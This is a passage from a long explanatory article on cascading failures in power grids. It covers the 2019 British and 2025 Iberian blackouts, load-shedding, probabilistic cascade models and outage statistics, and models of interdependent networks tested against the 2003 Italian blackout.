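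But the lightning was a common cause of the first losses, and the later ones were a cascade. Ofgem found that Hornsea's controls had shown the same instability ten minutes earlier without losing output. The wind farm's operator had planned a software update for 13 August, but installed it on 10 August, the day after the power cuts. Nobody has established why Little Barford's sensors disagreed, but the turbine stopped within a second of the lightning.

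Ofgem found no failure by the grid operator that led to the outage, because the rules did not require it to cover two large generators failing almost together. Ofgem was more critical of how the operator estimated the power lost in a single failure. For a line fault, the operator usually left out the small generators that the fault would disconnect, unless bad weather raised the risk or the extra cover was worth the cost. The grid was therefore secure against losing its largest source of power only if nothing else failed as a result. Ofgem calculated that a fault on the double line serving the Saltend group could have removed at least 1,600 megawatts in total, well over the reserve, and might have caused similar power cuts.

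### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

In Iberia, adjustments that solved one problem reduced the margin against another. Power swung back and forth across the grid from 12:03 and again from 12:19. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure to damp the swings, reconnecting lines and cutting Spanish exports. These measures raised the voltage, as the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, acknowledges in its report *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025).

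Voltage can rise when the current in a high-voltage line falls, because the line both produces and consumes reactive power. Production depends mainly on the line's voltage, while consumption grows with the square of the current. If the current halves, consumption falls to a quarter and production hardly changes, so the line supplies more reactive power to the grid and pushes the voltage up. Reconnecting idle lines adds to the effect.

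The swings had also lowered the voltage at times, so operators had disconnected some of the shunt reactors that hold it down. They began reconnecting the reactors by hand at 12:22. Red Eléctrica also ordered a gas power station in the south to start up to help control the voltage, but the station needed an hour and a half, so it would not have been ready until 14:00.

At 12:32 the voltage began to rise quickly. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules required most of these plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a typical setting a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for every unit of output, so the reduction removed about 100 megavolt-amperes of absorption just when the grid needed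 more.

The first of the three big trips, in Granada, removed another 165. The voltage on the main grid there was 417.9 kilovolts before the trip, well below the Spanish limit of 435, and rose to 424 afterwards. The relay had responded to the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, which can be too high even when the main grid is within its limits. The last readings at one substation in Badajoz before plants there disconnected were between 430 and 434 kilovolts, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), slides on the expert panel's earlier factual report.

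By ENTSO-E's figures, the three events removed 2,010 megawatts of generation within about 20 seconds. The size of the third loss is uncertain. Red Eléctrica put it at 834 megawatts and ENTSO-E at 928, while the change in frequency implies more than 1,100. Including smaller losses, Spain had lost about 2,500 megawatts by 12:33:18. Europe's fast reserve can cover 3,000 megawatts, so the amount of generation lost does not by itself explain the collapse.

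Spain ran out of ways to hold the voltage down, and the rest of Europe could not supply them. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so each area needs its own means of controlling voltage. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) notes that the abnormal voltages stayed largely within Spain and Portugal, while the frequency disturbance spread across the continent. Power did flow in from France, reaching 3,807 megawatts at 12:33:19.6, but this flow helped pull the Iberian generators out of step with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected less than two seconds later.

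### Did Spain meet the N-1 rule?

Red Eléctrica argues that the blackout went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. In its report, it counts the failures from the first power swing as N-1 to the loss of a nuclear reactor as N-12. Red Eléctrica has an interest in this argument because it was responsible for running the grid. The count is also misleading because earlier failures caused many of the later ones, and any cascade that goes on long enough will reach N-12.

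One transformer in Granada disconnected at 12:32:57, and within half a minute the whole peninsula was without power. The grid was therefore probably no longer N-1 secure by then, although the trade site Digital Substation reports that calculations that morning had found it secure.

Both can be true because the usual calculation leaves out what went wrong. Albustami and Taha explain that standard software calculates the settled flows and voltages on the main grid after each possible loss. It does not check the voltage that relays measure inside power plants, or whether those relays will trip before slower controls can respond. Many of the plants' settings were also wrong. The expert panel found that some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed, so a calculation that assumed they followed the rules would have been too optimistic.

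### Why load shedding did not help

In Britain, load shedding stopped the fall in frequency almost at once, but Spain's grid collapsed even though it disconnected far more demand. When the frequency in Spain fell to 49.5 hertz, automatic equipment began disconnecting pumps that push water uphill to store energy. It cut about 2,600 megawatts of this pumping in two steps. Starting at 49 hertz, it also disconnected industrial customers using about 1,400 megawatts, along with homes and businesses on local networks.

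The load-shedding equipment responded to falling frequency, which was a late sign of trouble. While Spain's grid was still synchronized with the rest of Europe, generators across the continent helped hold its frequency up. By the time the frequency fell far enough to start load shedding, plants had been disconnecting for more than 20 seconds and voltages were already too high in many places.

Disconnecting demand, known as load shedding, then made the voltage problem worse. The lines carried less power and so consumed less reactive power, and some of the disconnected equipment had been absorbing reactive power too. Red Eléctrica says this spread the high voltage into the northern half of the country. Spain's energy ministry was more cautious, saying load shedding "may have even contributed", as PV Tech's *Investigation finds renewables not responsible for Spain's April blackout* reports.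 Load shedding clearly pushed the voltage up, but nobody has shown how many extra generators it disconnected.

Spain was also short of power by this stage, so there was some reason to shed load. Plants kept disconnecting, and once the alternating-current lines to France disconnected, the peninsula lost its imports as well. A direct-current link, which operators had set to a constant flow, still sent 1,000 megawatts to France until the last seconds. Shedding load reduced the shortage, but it also raised the voltage, which was causing the shortage.

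More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. It would have slowed the fall in frequency, but the generators were disconnecting because of voltage. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe even with more inertia, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the final report. The simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

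Spain could probably have survived the Granada trip if the next loss had come much later, because operators could have switched in more of the idle reactors within minutes. But the trip helped raise the voltage towards the point at which the plants in Badajoz disconnected, so the next loss soon followed. The panel found that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds before the grid collapsed, and recommended that operators automate the reactors.

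## How do models describe a cascade inside one network?

Investigators took months to reconstruct the blackouts of 2003, 2019 and 2025, and each cascade followed a different path. Nobody can list every path the next one might take. Researchers therefore use models that include only a few features of a real grid to estimate how likely large cascades are and how that likelihood depends on margin. The best-known models differ mainly in what happens to the load of a failed part.

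### Load that takes another route

Motter and Lai's *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002) models a network in which every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. The load on a node is the number of shortest paths that cross it. Each node has a capacity of (1 + α) times its initial load, so α is its spare capacity as a fraction of that load.

The cascade starts when one node is removed. Traffic moves to the new shortest paths, every node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails, and the calculation repeats until no node is overloaded. If α is 0.2, a node that starts with 100 paths through it can handle 120. If another node fails and 30 more paths shift to it, it fails too, and its traffic moves again.

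The outcome depends on how evenly the network spreads its load. Motter and Lai built networks of about 5,000 nodes in which most nodes had few links and a handful had very many. With α at 0.2, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others, while removing a random node usually did little. In a network where every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with α as low as 0.05.

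They also ran the model on a map of the western US power grid, with 4,941 nodes. Removing a single heavily loaded node left less than half of the grid connected, even when every node could carry twice its initial load. That result is hard to reconcile with the N-1 rule. The model gives every node the same percentage of spare capacity, whereas planners add capacity where their simulations show it is needed. The model also assumes that flow takes the shortest path, which electricity does not do.

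### Load that falls on every survivor

Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005), in *A loading-dependent model of probabilistic cascading failure*, drop the map altogether. Their model, CASCADE, has n identical components with random initial loads, spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum. It runs as follows:

1. A disturbance adds the same load, D, to every component.
2. Every component whose load exceeds the limit fails.
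3. Each new failure adds a fixed load, P, to every survivor.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a round brings no new failures.

Suppose five components each have a load limit of 100 and start with loads of 96, 90, 83, 70 and 55. A disturbance adds 5 to every load, and each failure adds 8 to the load of every surviving component. The first component reaches 101 and fails, which raises the second to 103. The second then fails and raises the third to 104. When the third fails, the fourth reaches only 99, so the cascade stops at three failures. If every component had started with 2 units less, the disturbance would have raised the first only to 99 and nothing would have failed.

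"Load" here can stand for anything that brings a component closer to failure, including stress on operators or control systems. The least realistic assumption is that each failure affects all the survivors equally. In *An Interaction-Dependent Model for Probabilistic Cascading Failure*, Ghasemi, de Meer and Kantz relax this assumption by passing the same total load only to particular components. They suggest using more detailed models to identify those components.

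### Counting the failures that each failure causes

The branching process is simpler still, because it has no loads. Each failure causes a random number of further failures, with an average of λ, the propagation rate. If a disturbance causes θ failures on average, those cause θλ more, which cause θλ² more, and so on. When λ is below 1, the expected total is:

θ + θλ + θλ² + … = θ / (1 − λ)

Two initial failures with λ at 0.5 therefore lead to four in total, on average. With λ at 0.9 they lead to 20.

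Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004) showed in *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* that CASCADE behaves almost like a branching process when the number of components, n, is large. Each failure raises every load by P, so components that were within P of the limit also fail. The average number of these further failures is the propagation rate, λ = nP / (Lmax − Lmin), where Lmax and Lmin are the highest and lowest initial loads.

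The 2005 paper works through an example with 1,000 components and a limit of 1. The disturbance and each failure both add 0.0004, and the highest initial load is always 1. Raising the average load therefore means raising the minimum, which crowds more components near the limit. The branching formula gives these totals:

| Average load, as a share of the limit | λ | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
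| 60% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 4 |
| 78% | 0.91 | 10 |

At the critical load of 80%, λ reaches 1 and the formula no longer applies. At 90%, λ is 2, and there is an 80% chance that all 1,000 components fail and a 14% chance that none do. Adding ten percentage points of load therefore has little effect at 60% but a large effect at 80%.

At the critical load, the chance of exactly r failures falls roughly as r to the power −1.5, so a cascade of 100 failures is about 32 times less likely than one of 10. If cost is proportional to the number of failures, cascades of 100 contribute almost a third as much to the expected cost as cascades of 10. Well below the critical load, large cascades are so rare that they add almost nothing to the expected cost.

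The formula for λ also implies that many unlikely interactions can be as dangerous as a few likely ones. In a system of 1,000 components, λ is about 1 if each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing down any given component. Dobson, Carreras and Newman speculated in 2004 that controlling a grid over the internet could add many of these unlikely interactions.

### What outage records show

Utilities record the minute each line disconnects, which allows a rough estimate of λ. In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) sorted 8,864 outages from ten years of one utility's records into cascades and stages. A gap of more than an hour between outages started a new cascade, and a gap of more than a minute within a cascade started a new stage. They divided the number of outages after each cascade's first stage by the total number of outages, which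 gave a λ of 0.29.

*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) applied the same method to 14 years of records from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest. Those records overlap with the ten-year set, so the two estimates are not independent. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) studied a separate grid of about 200 lines. It counted 396 outages, 100 of them after the first stage, so λ was about 0.25.

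| Records | Which cascades | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grid, nine years | All | 0.25 |
| Bonneville, ten years | All | 0.29 |
| Bonneville, 14 years | All | 0.28 |
| Bonneville, 14 years | Weather-related | 0.55 |
| Bonneville, 14 years | Not weather-related | 0.13 |
| Bonneville, 14 years | Starting between 3 pm and 8 pm | 0.36 |
| Bonneville, 14 years | Starting at other times | 0.25 |

These figures measure how closely outages follow one another, so they do not distinguish a chain reaction from a storm that knocks down several lines independently. The average Bonneville line failed at a rate of 8.1 times a year during storms and 1.1 times a year otherwise. The weather-related figure of 0.55 therefore includes both cascades and common-cause failures, which Dobson and colleagues warn they cannot separate.

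Lines also fail simultaneously far more often than they would by chance. In the 14-year records, 8.4% of cascades began with exactly two simultaneous outages, compared with at most 0.2% if lines failed independently. Most of these pairs were neighbouring or parallel lines, probably because one fault at a substation can disconnect several lines.

Most cascades are short, and 84% of those in the same records ended with the first stage. But a branching process with λ fixed at 0.28 greatly underestimates how often long cascades occur. Under that model, cascades that start from a single outage become at least 250 times rarer with every ten additional outages, yet the ten-year records include one with 110 stages.

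Dobson and Carreras found that λ was 0.18 between the first and second stages, rose to 0.68 by the fourth step, and then levelled off at around 0.75. At that level, two new outages lead on average to about six more, compared with fewer than one if λ were a constant 0.29. A branching process that used the rising values closely matched the recorded distribution of cascade sizes, though Dobson and Carreras estimated those values from the same records.

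The rise may occur because each loss weakens the grid, as happened in Ohio, but selection may also explain part of it. Cascades on stormy days are more likely to continue, so they make up a growing share of the cascades that reach later stages. This would raise the average λ even if λ stayed constant within each cascade. Dobson (2018), in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric*, estimated that a cascade during a storm has a 3.7% chance of reaching ten or more stages, compared with 0.4% at other times.

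The number of stages in Dobson's data follows a Zipf distribution, in which the chance of exactly k stages is proportional to 1/kˢ. Here s is about 3, so doubling the number of stages makes a cascade about eight times rarer, whatever the starting number. Such distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than they would be if failures were independent. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) reports a similar pattern for the number of lines lost, with s = 2.56. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) extends the work to groups of lines that disconnect almost simultaneously, and again fits a Zipf distribution, using data from New York as well as Bonneville.

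Blackout sizes are heavy-tailed too. Dobson and colleagues cite analyses of 15 years of North American records in which the chance of a blackout falls roughly as a power of its size, with an exponent between −1 and −2. The exponent of −1.5 for a system at its critical load is in the middle of that range.

### Do grids drift towards the critical load?

That match led several researchers to argue that grids move towards the critical load without anyone intending it. Demand grows a little each year, so margins shrink and λ rises. Blackouts become larger and more frequent, and utilities respond by strengthening the lines that failed. Once the grid is reliable again, spending on further margin is hard to justify, and demand catches up with capacity. A simulation called OPA models both the growth in demand and the upgrades after blackouts.

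If the argument is right, a new safety measure may reduce blackouts only for a while, because utilities will use the extra margin to carry more power. Large blackouts would also be a normal result of how societies pay for grids.

There is good evidence that the models have a critical load. Dobson, Chen and colleagues (2002) investigated it in *Examining Criticality of Blackouts in Power System Models with Cascading Events*, using two power grid simulations and an early version of CASCADE. However, Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues (2020), in *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, call it a conjecture that real grids settle at this load.

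Their review also points out that the simulated evidence depends on how the model removes overloaded lines. Simulations that remove one line at a time, then recalculate the flows, produce power-law blackout sizes like the recorded ones. Similar simulations that remove all the overloaded lines at once produce mostly very small or very large blackouts. Real grids can lose lines either way. The Ohio lines sagged into trees one by one, but relays later disconnected several lines in Michigan in less than a second.

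The drift towards less margin is plausible, but the evidence that it ends at the critical load is weak. OPA has matched the sizes of past blackouts in the western grid, but Dobson and colleagues had to tune its weather setting to fit the outage records, which makes the match weaker evidence. Storms vary enormously in size, so they could produce a heavy tail of blackout sizes without a critical load. The measured λ stays below 1 even late in a cascade, but those measurements average over many ordinary days and count only power lines. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) finds that counting only one type of outage makes a system look further from the critical point than it is.

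### Which lines fail?

CASCADE and the branching process predict how many components fail, but not which ones. *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017) examines which components fail, using a model of the grids of the United States and southern Canada. The study used 46 snapshots of the network from 2008 to 2013, covering different seasons and levels of demand.

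Each simulated cascade began with the removal of three random lines. The model recalculated the flow on every remaining line, worked out how fast the overloaded ones would heat up, and removed the first to overheat. If the grid split, the model adjusted generation or shed load in each piece. It repeated these steps until no line was overloaded. The distribution of cascade sizes agreed well with Bonneville's records.

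Only 10.8% of the connections between substations ever failed from overload. The most vulnerable fifth of those, or 2.16% of all connections, accounted for about 85% of the overload failures. The 85% is a share of line failures, not of large blackouts. The vulnerable set was smaller still in any one snapshot, averaging 48 of 7,637 lines in Texas.

The vulnerable lines tended to be in the densely connected core of the network, where a line can take on power from many parallel routes when they fail. Lines on dead-end branches almost never overloaded. The same lines often overloaded in several snapshots, so past overloads are a useful guide to where to spend money, though Yang and colleagues caution that strengthening some lines could make others vulnerable. In the companion paper *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), Yang, Nishikawa and Motter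 found large groups of lines that tended to fail in the same cascades.

Large cascades, those that cut off at least 300 megawatts, tended to start with failures that were close to each other and to a vulnerable line. In the Bonneville records, however, when several lines failed at once, further outages were more common if the lines were separated (25% of cases) than if they were connected (16%). The two results measure different things, since a further outage may not cut off any customers. Weather may also explain the higher rate for separated lines, because pairs of separated lines were more common in weather-related cascades, and a storm that hits two distant lines is likely to hit a third.

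Starting each cascade with randomly chosen line failures is also a limitation, because some lines fail far more often than others. Some Bonneville lines had no initial outages in 14 years, while one averaged 23 a year. A vulnerable line matters less if the failures that would overload it almost never happen.

### When a map of the network misleads

Models like Motter and Lai's are criticized mainly for using the pattern of connections as a substitute for the physics. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They removed up to ten substations at a time from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid, choosing the substations at random or by their number of links, the power they carried, or the number of shortest paths through them. For each removal, they compared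 two measures based only on the pattern of connections with the size of the blackout in a power-flow simulation.

One of the map measures was connectivity loss, the average share of power stations that a substation can no longer reach. Its correlation with blackout size was only 0.477 across all the simulations, and 0.210 when the removals were random. Many removals with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. The map shows which substations have lost their routes to power stations, but not which of the remaining routes will overload.

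The choice of measure also changed which substations seemed most important. Removing the substations that lay on the largest number of shortest paths increased path lengths the most, and removing those with the most links reduced connectivity the most. But the largest blackouts came from removing the ten substations that carried the most power, which cut off 72% of demand on average. Removing ten at random cut off 20%, and removing the ten that carried the least power cut off 5%.

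The last figure bears on a 2009 claim by Wang and Rong, who used a map-based model to argue that attacks on lightly loaded parts of the western US grid could do disproportionate damage. Their paper drew attention from the US government and the press. Hines and colleagues measured load differently but found no support for the claim, so a government that acted on it would have protected the wrong substations.

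Some of Motter and Lai's conclusions still hold. Averaged over many simulations, the map measures and the power-flow model both showed that targeted attacks do more damage than random failures, and heavily loaded nodes were the most dangerous in both studies. Motter and Lai's model is a poor guide to any particular grid, but it explains reasonably well why uneven loads make a network fragile.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to CASCADE and the branching process, because they don't predict where failures spread. Their strength is estimating how often cascades grow large. Ren and Dobson calculated that a branching process with one year of outage data could estimate the chance of losing more than five lines more precisely than counting such cascades over nine years. Their calculation assumes that utilities already know how often the initial outages occur.

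Even the power-flow models of Hines and Yang leave out cascades caused by voltage problems, such as the 2025 blackout in Spain. Both assume that voltage stays close to normal and that lines fail because they carry too much power. A low risk estimate from a model of overloads is therefore little evidence that the risk from voltage is low.

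## Does dependence between networks make sudden collapse more likely?

The models in the previous section treat a power grid as a single network. But a grid needs communications to control it, and communications need electricity, so a failure might pass back and forth between the two and do more damage than it could in either alone. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) gave this idea its standard mathematical form. In the model, two networks that depend on each other can collapse completely after a loss that either would survive on its own. The mathematics is sound, but it is much less clear that real infrastructures depend on each other in the way the model requires, and the blackout that the paper uses as its main example fits the model badly.

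### The model, stage by stage

The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Each node in A is randomly paired with one node in B, and the two depend on each other, so if either fails, both fail. The links inside each network are also random. A node also fails if it is disconnected from the giant component of its own network.

The cascade starts with the random removal of a fraction 1 − p of the nodes in A, which leaves a fraction p. It then runs as follows:

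1. The removals break A into clusters, and every node outside A's giant component fails.
2. The partners of all the lost nodes fail in B. B's links join different pairs from A's, so B breaks up in different places, and every node outside its giant component fails.
3. The partners of those nodes fail in A, which breaks A up further.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until a stage brings no new failures.

The process ends with either a surviving mutually connected giant component or only small fragments, in which case nothing works. A mutually connected giant component is a large set of pairs that is connected through A's links alone and also through B's links alone.

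For two large random networks whose nodes have k links on average, the fraction m of nodes that still work at the end satisfies:

m = p(1 − exp(−km))²

A node has on average km links to working nodes within its own network. In a random network, the chance of having no such links is exp(−km), so the chance of having at least one is 1 − exp(−km). The formula squares this because a pair needs a link in A and another in B. The factor p is the chance that the pair survived the initial removal. The formula for a single network is the same but without the square.

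If p is too small, the only solution is m = 0. The collapse threshold for the two networks is p_c = 2.4554/k, compared with 1/k for a single network. With four links per node, the pair collapses once it has lost about 39% of its nodes, whereas a single network holds out until it has lost 75%. Solving the two formulas for k = 4 gives these results:

| Nodes removed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
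|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

Dependence makes little difference when losses are small. A planner who had only seen the two networks lose 10% or 20% of their nodes would have no reason to expect that losing 40% would destroy everything.

### Why the collapse is sudden

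A single network shrinks smoothly to nothing as it loses nodes, but the dependent pair collapses suddenly, from 31% of its nodes working just above the threshold to none just below it.

The square in the formula explains the jump. Suppose that only 1% of the nodes were still working, again with four links per node. A given node would have about a 4% chance of a link to one of them in each of A and B, but only about a 0.15% chance of a link in both. A working cluster of 1% could therefore support only about 0.15% of the nodes, and would shrink to nothing. In a single network with no nodes removed, the same cluster could support nearly 4%, so it would grow. Two dependent networks can therefore have a large working component or none, but not a small one.

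Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, a preprint with a fuller derivation, give equations for the size of the giant component after each stage. For k = 4 they produce the following:

| Stage | Still working, 35% removed | Still working, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 53% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 4 | 47% | 36% |
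| 8 | 46% | 30% |
| 12 | 46% | 22% |
| 14 | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

In the right-hand column, the cascade seems to die down before it speeds up. The second stage destroys 9% of the nodes and the eighth only 1.4%, but the fourteenth destroys 7% and the fifteenth destroys all the remaining nodes. The slow period gets longer as the initial loss approaches the threshold.

The jump is perfectly sharp only in an infinite network. In the simulations, with networks of 1,000 to 64,000 nodes, some pairs of networks survived a loss near the threshold while others with the same average number of links collapsed. The range of losses over which this happened narrowed as the networks grew. A national grid with a few hundred major substations would have a range of losses that might or might not cause collapse, rather than a single threshold.

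Dependence also reverses a well-known result about hubs, the nodes with unusually many links. Hubs hold a single network together when failures are random, and in very uneven networks some giant component survives almost any random loss. But two such networks that depend on each other collapse once the loss passes a threshold. A hub in A may depend on a node in B that has only one or two links, and the hub fails as soon as that node is cut off. For the same average number of links, an uneven network also has more of these poorly connected nodes. Buldyrev and colleagues compared networks of 50,000 nodes with an average of four links per node and found that the more unevenly the links were distributed, the smaller the loss that caused a collapse.

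The result about hubs assumes that nodes are paired at random across networks. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, cite later work which found that networks were generally robust to random failures when hubs depended on other hubs. A grid operator has good reason to give its most important substations the best communications, so assuming random pairing probably overstates the risk.

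### When only some nodes depend on the other network

Many real nodes can work without their partner, at least for a while. A telephone exchange with its own generator keeps working in a blackout. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) extended the model so that only a fraction of the nodes depend on the other network. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews the results. When 80% of the nodes were dependent, the networks collapsed abruptly, much as they did with full dependence. When 10% were dependent, the networks survived larger losses, and the giant component shrank gradually to nothing, as it does in a single network.

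A node that doesn't depend on a partner in another network can survive on the links in its own. If there are enough of these nodes, a small working cluster can sustain itself, and the decline becomes gradual rather than sudden.

Collapse can be gradual even if only one of the networks is largely independent of the other. In one simulation, 20% of the nodes in A depended on B and 75% of the nodes in B depended on A, and the collapse was gradual. With 70% and 60%, it was abrupt. This matters for power and communications, because most communication equipment needs electricity but a power station can often run for some time without instructions. A big difference in how well connected the two networks are has a similar effect, reducing both the threshold and the size of the jump.

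The distance between dependent nodes also affects how suddenly the networks collapse. In the basic model, a node can depend on a partner anywhere, whereas a real exchange usually takes its power from a nearby substation. Valdez and colleagues review models in which nodes lie on a square grid and each depends on a partner within some maximum distance. The collapse is gradual if that maximum is short and abrupt if it exceeds a critical distance.

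Under some conditions, the networks in these spatial models are stable until something destroys every node within a critical radius, after which the damage spreads until the whole system fails. The critical radius does not depend on the size of the system, so in principle one flood or earthquake could bring down networks of any size, even if it directly destroyed only a tiny fraction of them.

*Interdependent superconducting networks* (Bonamassa and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory version of this experiment, which nobody can run on a national grid. It used two layers of superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance when cold enough, separated by a film that blocked current but let heat through. When part of one layer stopped superconducting, it gained resistance and gave off heat. The heat could stop the neighbouring part of the other layer from superconducting,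 and that part then heated the first layer in return. At high currents, this feedback made the layers lose their superconductivity abruptly.

The experiment is good evidence that two-way dependence can cause an abrupt collapse in a physical system, where researchers can't choose the rules. It provides little evidence about infrastructure, though, because heat crosses the film everywhere and at once, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to a backup battery.

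### What happened in Italy

Buldyrev and colleagues present the Italian blackout of 28 September 2003 as a real example of the kind of cascade they model. Johnson, an accident researcher, reports that it affected more than 56 million people in Italy and parts of Switzerland and trapped 30,000 people on trains. According to Buldyrev and colleagues, the shutdown of power stations disabled parts of an internet communication network, which in turn shut down more power stations. They illustrate this with maps of their model running on data from the two Italian networks, in which the loss of one power station spreads back and forth until both networks have fragmented. Havlin and colleagues reprint the maps and call them a "cartoon of a typical cascade".

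The official report on Italy's 2003 blackout, however, describes a cascade that stayed within the power grid until the country was dark. UCTE, the association of grid operators in continental Europe, published it in 2004 as *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout*.

At 03:01 Italy was importing about a quarter of its power, much of it through Switzerland. The Swiss Mettlen-Lavorgo line, loaded to about 86% of its capacity, short-circuited through a tree. A safety device blocked attempts to reconnect it because the voltages at its two ends were too far out of step. The line's power shifted to other lines and pushed the nearby Sils-Soazza line to about 110% of its capacity. Sils-Soazza could carry that load for about 15 minutes before it sagged too low.

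The Swiss coordination centre did not know about the time limit. Ten minutes after the first failure, it telephoned the Italian control room and asked for a 300-megawatt cut in imports, which took another ten minutes. The cut was too small, and UCTE judged that the right response would have been to shut down the pumps, which were using about 3,500 megawatts to store energy in Italian reservoirs. At 03:25, 24 minutes after the first failure, the Sils-Soazza line also hit a tree. Nobody had restored the grid's margin, so the two failures count as simultaneous. Within about 12 seconds, the remaining lines into Italy had disconnected.

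When Italy's grid separated from the rest of Europe's, the country was suddenly short of about 6,600 megawatts. Automatic defences designed for such a shortage disconnected the pumps and then customers, about 10,900 megawatts in all, which briefly stopped the fall in frequency at around 49 hertz. But generators kept shutting down, and the country eventually lost about 14,200 megawatts of supply, including the imports. Load shedding and the automatic response of the remaining generators and customers covered all but about 1,900 megawatts of this loss. Two and a half minutes after the separation, the frequency fell below 47.5 hertz, and the remaining generators disconnected to prevent damage.

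According to UCTE, 21 large thermal units shut down before the frequency reached 47.5 hertz. The causes it lists include turbine protection, hot exhaust gas, low voltage, and relays with cautious settings, but not loss of communications. The listed cause closest to a loop through another industry is low pressure in a metallurgical gas pipeline, which UCTE groups with other causes for a handful of units. Like UCTE, Berizzi (2004), in *The Italian 2003 blackout*, attributes the blackout to Italy falling out of step with the rest of Europe and to load shedding that could not make up for the lost imports.

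Italy's grid had survived a similar separation on 20 May 1993, when most of the country lost its connection to the rest of Europe and 4,100 megawatts of imports. Load shedding held the frequency at around 48.8 hertz. UCTE attributes the different outcome in 2003 mainly to violent swings in power and voltage as the lines disconnected, which is also a cause within the power grid rather than in its dependence on another network.

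Communications did fail about three hours after the collapse. From 06:31, a telecommunications outage left the national control centre in Rome without data from the grid around Florence and north of Rome. The outage reached Naples and Palermo at 08:50, and the control centre did not get all its data back until 13:17. Remote switching also failed at important substations in the south, so crews had to drive there and operate the equipment by hand. UCTE says that the loss of data around Florence had little effect on the restoration time, but that the wider outage complicated the work in the centre and south. The last customers got their power back after more than 18 hours.

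The Italian blackout therefore did involve a loop, since it damaged communications and that damage hindered the return of power. The loop prolonged the blackout but did not enlarge it. Korkali and colleagues make the same distinction, and point out that the simple network models imply the opposite.

The error seems to have entered through a citation. For their account of Italy, Buldyrev and colleagues cite *Modelling interdependent infrastructures using interacting dynamical models* (Rosato, Issacharoff and colleagues, 2008), which says that the communication failures hindered restoration, but does not say that they shut down power stations. The 2008 paper models effects in only one direction, from the high-voltage grid to GARR, the internet backbone for Italian research. In the model, a grid fault can have an amplified effect on internet service even when the coupling is moderate. GARR was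 not the grid's control system, and Korkali and colleagues note that such systems generally run on private networks rather than the public internet.

The back-and-forth version has nevertheless been popular. Havlin and colleagues repeat it in their review, and so does *Towards a Realistic Model for Failure Propagation in Interdependent Networks* (Sturaro, Silvestri and colleagues, 2015), which is otherwise critical of the Buldyrev model.

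A weaker claim, that the operators communicated poorly, is easier to defend. Bialek, in *Critical Interrelations Between ICT and Electricity System*, argues that the operators in Italy and Switzerland responded late because they lacked the systems they needed to cooperate. This fits the UCTE timeline. The Swiss operator also failed to send a fax that an agreed emergency procedure required. SFOE, the Swiss energy office, put more of the blame on Italy for reacting too slowly to the Swiss request. The two accounts disagree about who should have acted faster, but in both, the telephone worked and the operators did not exchange the right information in time.

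### When connections reduce the risk

In Buldyrev's model, links between networks only pass on failures, but real links usually exist because they are useful. Korkali and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by coupling a 2,383-node model of the Polish power grid to a communication network. They made the communication network by copying the grid and moving 10% of its links at random, since communication lines tend to follow power lines but not exactly.

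In their simulations, some nodes fail at random, and power shifts to other lines and may overload them. A control centre collects measurements from every part of the grid that it can still reach, works out the best emergency cuts in generation and demand, and sends the instructions back. The most overloaded line then disconnects, and the process repeats until no line is overloaded or 30 minutes of simulated time have passed. The three versions of the model differ in how failures cross between the networks:

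| Version | Effect of a power failure on communications | Effect of a communication failure on power | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | None, because batteries always work | The control centre loses contact with that node | Safer |
| Intermediate | A node that has lost half its load has a 50% chance of losing communications | The control centre loses contact with that node | Safer, but less so |
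| Vulnerable | Communication nodes can fail | Generators and customers at that node disconnect at once | More dangerous |

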